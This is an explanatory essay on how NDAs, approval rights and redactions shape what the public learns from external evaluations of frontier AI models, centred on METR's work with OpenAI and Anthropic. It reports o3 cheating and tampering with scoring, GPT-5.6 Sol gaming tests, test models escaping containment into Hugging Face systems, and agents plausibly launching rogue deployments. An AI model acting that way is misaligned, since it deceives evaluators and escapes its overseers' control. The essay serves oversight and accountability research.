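# What AI developers let outsiders see: the terms of external model evaluations and the disclosure of lobbying contacts

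## How outsiders learn about AI developers, and how conditions change what they learn

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies hold much of the evidence about how safe their models are, including test results, incident logs and the settings of internal safeguards. Legislators, customers, journalists and researchers see only the part that becomes public. Developers write some of this themselves and publish it alongside new models. Outsiders also have two sources that the developer does not write alone. Independent evaluators test the models or examine the company's practices, and report what they find. Public registers list the meetings, spending and written submissions through which companies try to shape AI policy.

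An external evaluator gets access to a model under an agreement with the company it evaluates, and that agreement often limits what the evaluator may publish. A lobbying register contains only the contacts that a law or code requires people to record. Readers need to know these conditions to interpret a favourable evaluation or an empty register.

### The terms

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that does both. Until recently, most of this work was done remotely. The developer let the evaluator send prompts to a model through an interface, usually before release. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator works inside the developer, with nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*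 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids an evaluator to reveal information it receives, except as the contract allows. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under these terms, even an evaluator's own findings about an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. The contracts also give OpenAI publication approval, which is the right to decide whether an evaluator's report may appear at all. The evaluator must submit a planned publication to OpenAI and wait for written approval.

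A redaction right is narrower. It lets the developer have specified information removed from a report before publication, but the report is still published. Under an arrangement in place since October 2026, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

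A redaction statement is the evaluator's public statement of whether the developer removed material and whether the evaluator's conclusions depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four developers, opens with one. METR says there that, apart from places marked in the text, no redacted information from any participant was important to its conclusions. Readers of such a statement have to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence they cannot see. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that the public version lacks and tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence shaped its conclusions.

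An attestation is a developer's formal written confirmation of a fact that the evaluator could not establish independently. For example, an evaluator who tests a model in May cannot tell whether the company releases the same model in June, but a company officer can sign a statement that it does. The reader then relies on the developer's word, which is weaker than the evaluator's own evidence but still has some value, because signing a false statement can have consequences for the signer.

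A lobbying contact is a communication with a public official meant to influence a law, rule, policy or government decision. For example, a policy director might phone a minister's adviser to ask for a later deadline in a bill. A contact record is a published entry that lists who met which official, when, and on what subject. An entry in a ministry's list might give a minister's name, a company's name, a date and the words "AI regulation". A freedom-of-information request is a legal demand that a public body release records it holds, subject to listed exemptions. A journalist who sees that entry can request the minutes of the meeting, and the ministry may release them with a paragraph on the company's product plans blacked out.

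### Why developers hold back, and why outsiders want more

Trade secrets are the most common concern. Evaluators who work inside a company see research plans and internal tools, and they pick up what Charnock and colleagues call tacit knowledge, such as how the engineers approach a security problem. They learn some of it by accident, in a corridor or from a neighbour's screen. In October 2026, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that the companies feared evaluators' staff would carry proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

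Remote access can also leak secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that if a model's interface returns the probabilities behind its choice of words, an evaluator can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. They also warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model, or study the filters that screen out harmful requests, learns ways around the safeguards that would be useful to an attacker.

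User privacy is a simpler matter, because people who typed their medical or business questions into a chatbot did not agree to let an outside examiner read them. Reuters reported that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models even from the METR staff who otherwise have employee-level access.

External evaluation also carries legal risk, because a court can demand an evaluator's files. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, cite the case of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on a breach at the bank. They also see voluntary schemes as unfair, because a developer that invites scrutiny takes on reputational and legal risks that a developer that refuses it avoids. Some developers may therefore stop inviting evaluators or give them less to look at. For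 the public, the best argument for confidentiality is that developers may not grant any access without it.

Outsiders argue that an evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers may miss a dangerous ability that a deeper examination would reveal. Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. And some risks can't be found by examining the model alone. In July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The weaknesses were in OpenAI's containment and monitoring, which an outsider with remote access to the model would have had little chance to examine.

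Outsiders also want developers' claims checked. A company may have assured the public that its monitoring works, while an evaluator with inside access finds that the monitor missed unauthorised actions by AI agents. The company would be especially reluctant to see that finding published.

Different reasons for secrecy support different contract clauses. Trade secrets, security details and customers' data are specific facts, so a redaction right can protect them while the evaluator still publishes its conclusion. Embarrassment comes from the conclusion itself, so only a right to approve publication protects a company from it. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to bear the reputational and legal risks, because assessments are meant to find such problems. The case for a redaction right is therefore much stronger than the case for publication approval. OpenAI also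 justifies its review as a check on factual accuracy, and evaluators do make mistakes. But a company can correct mistakes by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply, without the power to block the report.

Cases are harder when a company's secret is also evidence of risk. A training method might be a company's main advantage over its rivals and also the reason its model conceals its reasoning. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that overlaps like this lead to arguments and redactions. No contract clause can remove the conflict, but a clause can affect whether readers find out that something is missing.

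### When silence counts as bad news

When a company withholds information, how much readers lose depends on what they infer from the omission. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, at first in the case of shopkeepers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may label the box or leave it bare, but may not lie. A rational buyer who sees the label "at least six apples" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing seven. The buyer also concludes that a bare box is empty, so the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this process unravelling. A seller with the fullest box labels it, which leaves the next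 fullest as the best unlabelled box, so a seller with that box labels it too, and so on down to the empty box.

Grossman's result requires that the seller's statements be true, that buyers can verify them afterwards at no cost, and that making them costs the seller almost nothing. Buyers must also know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box.

In the same year, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. Because he can always reveal everything, whatever he chooses to report will leave the buyer with an opinion at least as high as the full facts would. A rational buyer's opinions are also correct on average, so if they are never too low, they cannot be too high either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by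 concealing data.

Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. A reader might treat a developer's summary of outside tests the same way. If the summary covers five of twenty tests, the other fifteen were probably no better than the weakest of the five. The reader has to know that there were twenty tests to infer this.

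Milgrom acknowledged this weak point. His model assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that one could drop the assumption by making the amount of data uncertain, but left that work to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later economists took from the paper the explanation, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) summarise it in *Random Disclosure Costs*, that managers cannot prove they have no information. Some managers have no forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and investors cannot tell the difference. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) lists variants of the argument, including one in which the sender holds a number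 of yes-or-no results and may show any selection of them.

How much bad news can hide this way? Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation, adapted from earlier work by Jung and Kwon, for the cut-off below which an informed sender stays silent. When disclosure costs nothing, it reduces to

q(μ − τ) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx,

with the integral running over all values up to τ. Here q is the chance that the sender knows nothing, μ is the average quality, F(x) is the chance that quality is at most x, and τ is the cut-off. Take quality scores that fall evenly between 0 and 100. If the sender is ignorant half the time, the cut-off is about 41, and an informed sender conceals every score below that. If the sender is ignorant one time in ten, it drops to about 24. At q = 0 it is zero, and Grossman's result returns.

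Firms may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, for instance when competitors or litigants could use the information. Bertomeu and colleagues add this cost to the same theory. In their model, the sender privately knows the value of the news, x, and the cost of releasing it, c, and discloses only if x − c is at least the value the market places on silence. Dye's case is the one where c is either zero or infinite. In general, the silent group includes both firms with bad news and firms with good news that is costly to release. This describes AI developers fairly well. A company that withholds a report to protect a training method looks the same from outside as one that does so to protect its reputation.

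In this model, firms disclose despite the cost when very bad outcomes are common enough, because the market then thinks very poorly of a silent firm. That depends on an audience that draws this harsh conclusion from silence, and real audiences often do not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, much as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports rarely get such feedback, since a problem that a company kept quiet may not surface for years, if ever.

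### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They show how publication terms change what a reader can conclude when the quality of the test stays the same.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem. A test finds the problem in 75% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If evaluators test every model, they find the problem in 150 and issue clean reports on the other 850, 50 of which also have it.

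| Publication terms | What the reader sees | Models in that group | With a serious problem | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators test every model and publish freely | A clean report | 850 | 50 | 5.9% |
| Developers' edits make 60% of bad reports look clean | A clean-looking report | 940 | 140 | 14.9% |
| Same edits, but evaluators must state when material findings are missing | A clean-looking report with no such statement | 850 | 50 | 5.9% |
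| Evaluators test half the models and publish every report | No report | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Evaluators test half the models, and developers silently block bad reports | No report | 575 | 175 | 30.4% |

Editing makes 90 of the 150 bad reports look clean, which raises the chance of a problem behind a clean-looking report from 5.9% to two and a half times that. Readers can allow for this if they know that developers can edit reports and roughly how often they do. Otherwise, they will still believe the chance is 5.9%.

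The compulsory statement brings the figure back to 5.9% even though developers still edit the reports. The 90 altered reports now carry a notice that distinguishes them from the truly clean ones, and the findings themselves can stay secret. This requires evaluators to state whether the missing material mattered. If they could say only that something was missing, and developers also cut harmless trade secrets from 40% of the truly clean reports, the notice would appear on 430 clean-looking reports, 110 of them about models with a serious problem. A reader who saw the notice would put the chance of a serious problem at about 26%, which is high enough to worry about but far from the certainty that a notice about material findings gives in this example.

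The last two rows illustrate Dye's argument. When evaluators publish everything, a missing report means only that nobody tested the model, so the reader's estimate stays at the initial 20%. When developers can secretly block bad reports, readers can't tell the 75 models with blocked reports from the 500 that nobody tested, and a missing report becomes a moderately bad sign for all of them. If readers could tell them apart, it would be a very bad sign for the 75 and no sign for the 500. Developers that block bad reports therefore gain at the expense of those whose models were never tested.

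The result depends a lot on how common testing is. If evaluators test 90% of models and developers still block unfavorable reports, a model with no published report has a 66% chance of having a problem. If evaluators test every model and readers know it, a missing report means there is certainly a problem, so a developer gains nothing by blocking it. Readers could therefore learn much of what publication would reveal from a public list of evaluations that have begun, even without the findings. Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw before findings appear, as one way to ease developers' fears. Such a clause recreates the situation in the last row of the table unless somebody announces the withdrawal.

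The example makes two simplifying assumptions. The first, which favors developers, is that models are chosen for evaluation at random. If developers instead submit the models they feel confident about, the untested models are worse than average, and the absence of a published report is a worse sign than it appears in the table. The second, which favors evaluators, is that evaluations never produce false alarms. If they did, some unfavorable reports would be wrong, and a developer's right to review a draft for errors would make the published record more accurate.

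### What a record of contacts can support

Lobbying registers record partial evidence of a company's attempts to change a law or a decision, and each kind of evidence supports a different inference. They do not record whether the attempts succeeded, which is what readers usually want to know.

A company's total spending on lobbying is evidence of effort. If the total doubles in a year, the company is probably lobbying harder or on more subjects. The total does not show which officials heard from the company or what it asked them for. It is also a poor guide to effectiveness, since a firm with ten hired lobbyists and no success will report more spending than one whose chief executive can call a minister directly.

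A list of a minister's meetings is evidence of who had access. If it shows thirty meetings with AI developers in a year and two with consumer groups, a reader learns that the minister had more chances to hear the developers' arguments. The stated subject of a meeting is often too vague to add much. "To discuss artificial intelligence" could describe a request to weaken a bill, a request to strengthen it, or a courtesy visit.

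The text that a company submitted is evidence of what it wanted and, unlike the other records, can be compared with the final law. Suppose a draft law requires a yearly outside audit, a developer writes to ask for the deletion of that clause, and the final law has no audit in it. The match makes it more likely that the developer influenced the law but does not prove it, because officials may already have decided to drop the clause, a dozen other companies may have asked for the same thing, or the legislature may have traded the clause away for votes on something else. Records from closer to the decision would be better evidence, such as an internal memo that gives the company's argument as the reason for the change. Governments seldom publish such memos unprompted, so getting one generally requires a freedom-of-information request, which may be refused under exemptions for policy advice or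 commercial secrets.

For the same reason, a recorded meeting does not prove influence. The official may have listened and then done the opposite. Nor does a missing record prove that no meeting took place. Dye's argument applies here, because a missing record is informative only if people know that the rule covers every contact and that officials follow it. If the rule covers ministers but not their advisers, or formal meetings but not calls and text messages, a missing record is equally consistent with a company that made no contact and one that phoned an adviser.

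## Testing under non-disclosure agreements: METR's work with OpenAI and the four-company exercise

METR's first model evaluations appeared in March 2023 and covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. The team tested whether the models could act on their own in dangerous ways, for example by acquiring money or computers and copying themselves. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4, but the team could not retrain them and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in GPT-4's system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. It wrote that nobody could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities until the team had tested that version and done its own retraining.

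The team later compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released one and reported, in an appendix to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), that the released model completed a few more of the pilot tasks. OpenAI's additional training between the two versions may explain the small difference. Still, the public received a somewhat more capable model than the one outsiders had checked.

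Some people began to think of METR as an auditor, and METR eventually published a correction saying that it had audited neither model. The 2023 tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under NDAs, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release decision, and METR considered its access too limited for a proper evaluation.

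METR's lack of a right to disclose its findings matters most to a reader. An auditor's clean opinion is reassuring because the auditor would have had to report a serious problem. In 2023 the companies could have kept one private, so the lack of a public warning about GPT-4 or Claude was only weak evidence that METR had found no serious problem.

### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

A contract can also keep secret who paid for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a collection of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On December 20 OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, as Fortune (2025) reported. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

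Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Besides funding the benchmark, OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It also had the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was to withhold.

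Epoch left the ownership and access out of its December announcement and explained them after a contractor complained publicly that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. The contract explains only some of the secrecy, because by Epoch's own account it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and many of them never heard this.

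OpenAI's role affects how to interpret the 25% score, because a company that holds the problems and answers could raise its score by training a model on them or using them to choose among experimental models. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems, and nothing in the dispute showed that it had broken that agreement. But readers of the December announcement did not know that OpenAI had the answers, so they could not take into account that it might have used them. Epoch was still finishing the 50-problem set that would let it check the score with solutions no developer had seen.

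The contract restricted disclosure of a fact about the sponsor but left Epoch free to test any model on the problems and publish the scores. METR, by contrast, openly names OpenAI as a company it works with, but their agreements give OpenAI a say over what METR publishes.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both. Its *Funders* page now lists its work for companies by year and project, including the original FrontierMath commission and two more OpenAI projects from 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The notes to its benchmark data, which Our World in Data republishes, state that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch set these rules itself and could drop them. While they stand, a new Epoch benchmark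 with no named sponsor means that either no company paid a large sum for it or Epoch has broken a public promise.

### o3: fifteen days and OpenAI's own summary

METR evaluated o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, before OpenAI released them in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in their system card that METR's work took 15 days and covered earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training). As with GPT-4, the versions METR tested differed slightly from the ones OpenAI released. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them.

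Few outsiders, if any, had access to o3 for much longer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed companies about the longest continuous access they had given an external evaluator. For o3, OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks". Some testers apparently had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

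In the same survey, OpenAI said that evaluators could freely publish results from their own tests of the released model. Results from before the release fell under an NDA, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI also said it had the final say over its system cards, although it showed evaluators its summaries of their work before publishing them.

The o3 system card contains a summary of this kind, written by OpenAI, with a link to METR's full report. In the card, OpenAI did not mention that METR had needed permission to publish, or state whether OpenAI had removed anything from the report.

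The summary OpenAI published included some unwelcome results. METR had caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one exercise, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but warned that the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal whether it was. Because OpenAI controlled the text, readers cannot tell from the summary whether it left out other unwelcome results.

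### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it gave METR all the key background information METR requested. In some tests, METR could read the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought the model was probably unable to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and operate outside human control. METR expected these conclusions to hold for slightly more capable successors.

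METR could not determine from tests of the finished model alone whether training had taught the model to hide the kind of reasoning METR was looking for, or whether OpenAI had an internal tool that made the model far more capable than it appeared. METR therefore drew up an assurance checklist of assumptions behind its conclusions and asked OpenAI to confirm them. OpenAI published summarised examples of its answers.

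| What METR had to assume | OpenAI's answer, in summary | Why METR could not test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not given GPT-5 a reason to hide relevant information or otherwise mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model |
| GPT-5 was not a large jump over existing models in its ability to underperform on purpose or sabotage research | METR's measurements fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason why the reasoning traces would be harder to monitor than METR assumed | METR did not know how much computing power had gone into training |
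| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique or tool that drastically improved performance | METR could not search OpenAI's internal research |

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. In the system card, OpenAI also reported METR's view that the background information had allowed much higher confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations.

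Readers have less reason for confidence than METR, because METR saw the full answers and the public has only examples that OpenAI summarised. The phrase "no direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, such as when training on the model's final answers also changes how it reasons. "No known evidence" would be true even if nobody had looked very hard. An honest company has good reason to qualify its answers, since it cannot vouch for what it does not know, but the same qualifications would make a misleading answer hard to expose.

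The published table also doesn't list who confirmed the answers, which makes it weaker than a signed attestation. The checklist is still much better than leaving the assumptions unstated, because it committed OpenAI to specific answers that an employee who knew otherwise could contradict. METR later asked Anthropic for similar assurances while reviewing one of the company's risk reports.

METR disclosed in a "note on independence" that OpenAI had reviewed METR's report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later wrote in an online comment that the redactions were further details and specific language from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public report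 not meant as robust formal oversight.

A list like Sato's reveals few secrets and helps readers see where to be careful. An outsider would need the checklist's wording to judge how much OpenAI had committed itself to. METR gave OpenAI the interim report six days before publishing its final report on August 7. Without the context about the interim report, readers have a harder time judging whether METR's work could have changed anything about the launch.

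METR thought the evaluation came too late for some purposes. Several of the risks it studied could arise while a company uses a model internally, or if someone steals the model. If METR had found a serious danger of this kind, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model.

Three months later, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with external evaluators. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator would need permission even to explain its restrictions in detail. The rule on unreleased models also covers unreleased versions, so results from an early checkpoint could remain confidential after the finished model is released. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI did not say which evaluators had signed which terms, so METR's contract may have differed.

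METR also restricts access within its own staff. Only researchers working on an evaluation may see a non-public model's outputs, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). These rules protect the company's secrets, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to check the team's judgement, including on whether a redaction matters.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: more information and the same veto

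When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had some of the access it had previously lacked. It could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and it could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated its answers to key parts of a questionnaire from the four-company exercise earlier that year. METR did not say in its post how long it had the model.

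In an unusually frank note on independence at the top of the post, METR disclosed that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The two sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information and intellectual property, and that OpenAI would not be approving METR's conclusions about risk. METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or lead to any other changes it considered problematic. It gave no list of redactions like the one Sato had provided for GPT-5.

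METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

This right mattered more than usual because METR's measurements had partly failed. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

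METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also used OpenAI's reports of internal incidents when discussing the company's ability to catch misbehaviour. An evaluator that learns less from its own tests depends more on what the company supplies. OpenAI's veto applied to conclusions that relied on such information while it remained non-public. METR noted that some of what it wanted to know would require deep access to internal systems, which OpenAI began to offer on-site assessors later in the year.

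METR's statement that OpenAI did not interfere is good evidence about this review, but weaker evidence that the informal understanding would hold in a harder case. METR found that Sol did not reach the most serious level of self-improvement risk in OpenAI's own safety framework, so OpenAI had little reason to fight the conclusion. A communications and legal team might not approve a report saying that a model was too dangerous to launch, and an informal understanding would give METR little to rely on if the team refused.

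### One public report on four companies

A month before the Sol evaluation, METR had published a report under quite different terms. The Frontier Risk Report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. It examines the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, and it assesses each company as a whole instead of testing one model at its launch. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the exercise and negotiating the agreements.

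Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent all four companies a draft. They could comment on the text but had no right to approve it, and METR made some minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

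Under this procedure, the companies controlled their facts and METR controlled its conclusions. METR called it a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit certain reports for approval. However, OpenAI still had approval rights over METR's Sol evaluation the following month.

A company could also leave the exercise for any reason, without an announcement, until it approved any non-public information for the public report. Readers therefore cannot tell whether companies other than the four named ones started and withdrew, and the report cannot support a conclusion about companies outside the four. If a company left because its private report was bad, the published group would look better than the full group METR examined.

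The option to withdraw could also influence a report on companies that never used it. Each company could withdraw until it approved its information, so it still had that option while deciding what to hold back. If a company disliked METR's objections to a redaction, it could leave, and METR would lose the participant and the work already done. METR doesn't describe any company threatening this, but an evaluator that knows a participant can leave has a reason to give way even without a threat.

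The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. METR noted a redaction in the report only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the report did not mark these removals.

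### Whether working relationships distorted the conclusions

METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the exercise. This reliance was one reason for the silent exit option and for METR's high bar for contesting redactions. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR nevertheless stood by its claims and conclusions.

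METR described the exercise more confidently in *Progress Report March* (2026), an update for its supporters. It called the Frontier Risk Report more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risk, and said that broader analysis and deeper access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The update does not mention the silent exit, the redactions or the influence of relationships. METR may well be right about the report's rigour, since earlier evaluators had less information and less control over their reports, but the remaining caveats still matter.

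Decent evidence supports METR's defence. The report's main finding is that the four companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This finding is unwelcome to all four companies, and none of them could veto it. METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies do give it model access and usage credits. It also volunteered the information that critics now use against it, which an evaluator trying mainly to please companies would be unlikely to do.

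All of this is stronger support for the general finding than for any claim about a single company. Four companies share the embarrassment of that finding, whereas a finding that one of them was much worse than the rest would embarrass that company alone and put far more strain on METR's relationship with it. METR also tried not to invite such comparisons. The lack of a clear ranking in the report is therefore no evidence that the four were about equally safe.

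The omitted claims are harder to assess. A careful writer drops claims that are hard to defend and beside the point, but these omissions would distort the report if METR applied that standard more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. METR does not say whether it did. An outsider would have to compare the private reports with the public one to find out, and only METR has all of them.

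METR also depends on developers for access. A reader commented under the report's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR can test a released model without its developer's help, and sometimes does. But it marks 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports on its website as partnerships with developers, and the other three all concern models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. It cannot test unreleased models or see internal incident records without the developer's permission. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy that commits it to disclose conflicts it cannot remove, and it has since written principles for these engagements, but disclosing the dependence does not give it another way to get access.

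These pressures push towards a more favourable report, so readers should trust the report's warnings more than its reassurances. Despite the companies' redactions and its own wish to keep their goodwill, METR reported that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. If those pressures affected this finding, the full evidence for it is probably stronger. METR also found that agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. Readers have to trust METR that nothing important to this more reassuring finding is missing. METR's openness about the exercise's faults is a good reason to trust it, but its second assessment, which ran from August to October 2026, would be easier to trust if METR disclosed the number of redactions and named any company that left.

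## METR at Anthropic: from reviewing reports to employee-like access

Anthropic publishes risk reports that state how dangerous it believes its models are and why. In August 2025 it began officially sending METR drafts of these reports to review. This let METR see how Anthropic had reached its conclusions, which tests of a finished model do not reveal, and compare the full text with the version meant for the public. Over the next fifteen months Anthropic showed METR far more of its internal evidence and, for one METR team, gave up the power to block publication. But it cut much more from an assessment that METR published in November 2026 than from any of the earlier reviews described here.

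### The first review

The first report dealt with sabotage, the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic considered this risk very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning might be overconfident.

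METR received both the complete draft and the version with Anthropic's planned cuts. Anthropic asked it to say publicly whether it agreed with the reasons for the cuts, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the cuts small. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the unmarked passages were complete.

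METR also thought readers needed to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic responded by adding some details and disclosing that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computing power needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic did not publish the estimate, and METR could not directly verify it. METR said the redactions on this subject were the only ones that mattered to its assessment, so readers can tell fairly precisely where the public case is incomplete.

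METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as it had asked OpenAI to do for GPT-5. METR could publish the list but not Anthropic's answers, though it could describe how one answer changed. Anthropic first indicated that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An honest company can evidently give a wrong assurance because nobody has looked closely enough, so OpenAI's similar answer on GPT-5 calls for some caution.

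METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed. Anthropic let it privately interview staff who had not seen the answers, and asked for volunteers on Slack. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under their NDA and changed nothing. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had improved its report. Readers got a better risk report but could not see all the weaknesses METR had found in the draft.

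### The Opus 4.6 review

METR changed this practice for its next review, published in March 2026. It reviewed both the February 11 draft and Anthropic's March 3 revision, published both reviews, and recommended the earlier review to readers (METR, 2026). Comparing the reviews shows that the revision removed two significant and six minor objections.

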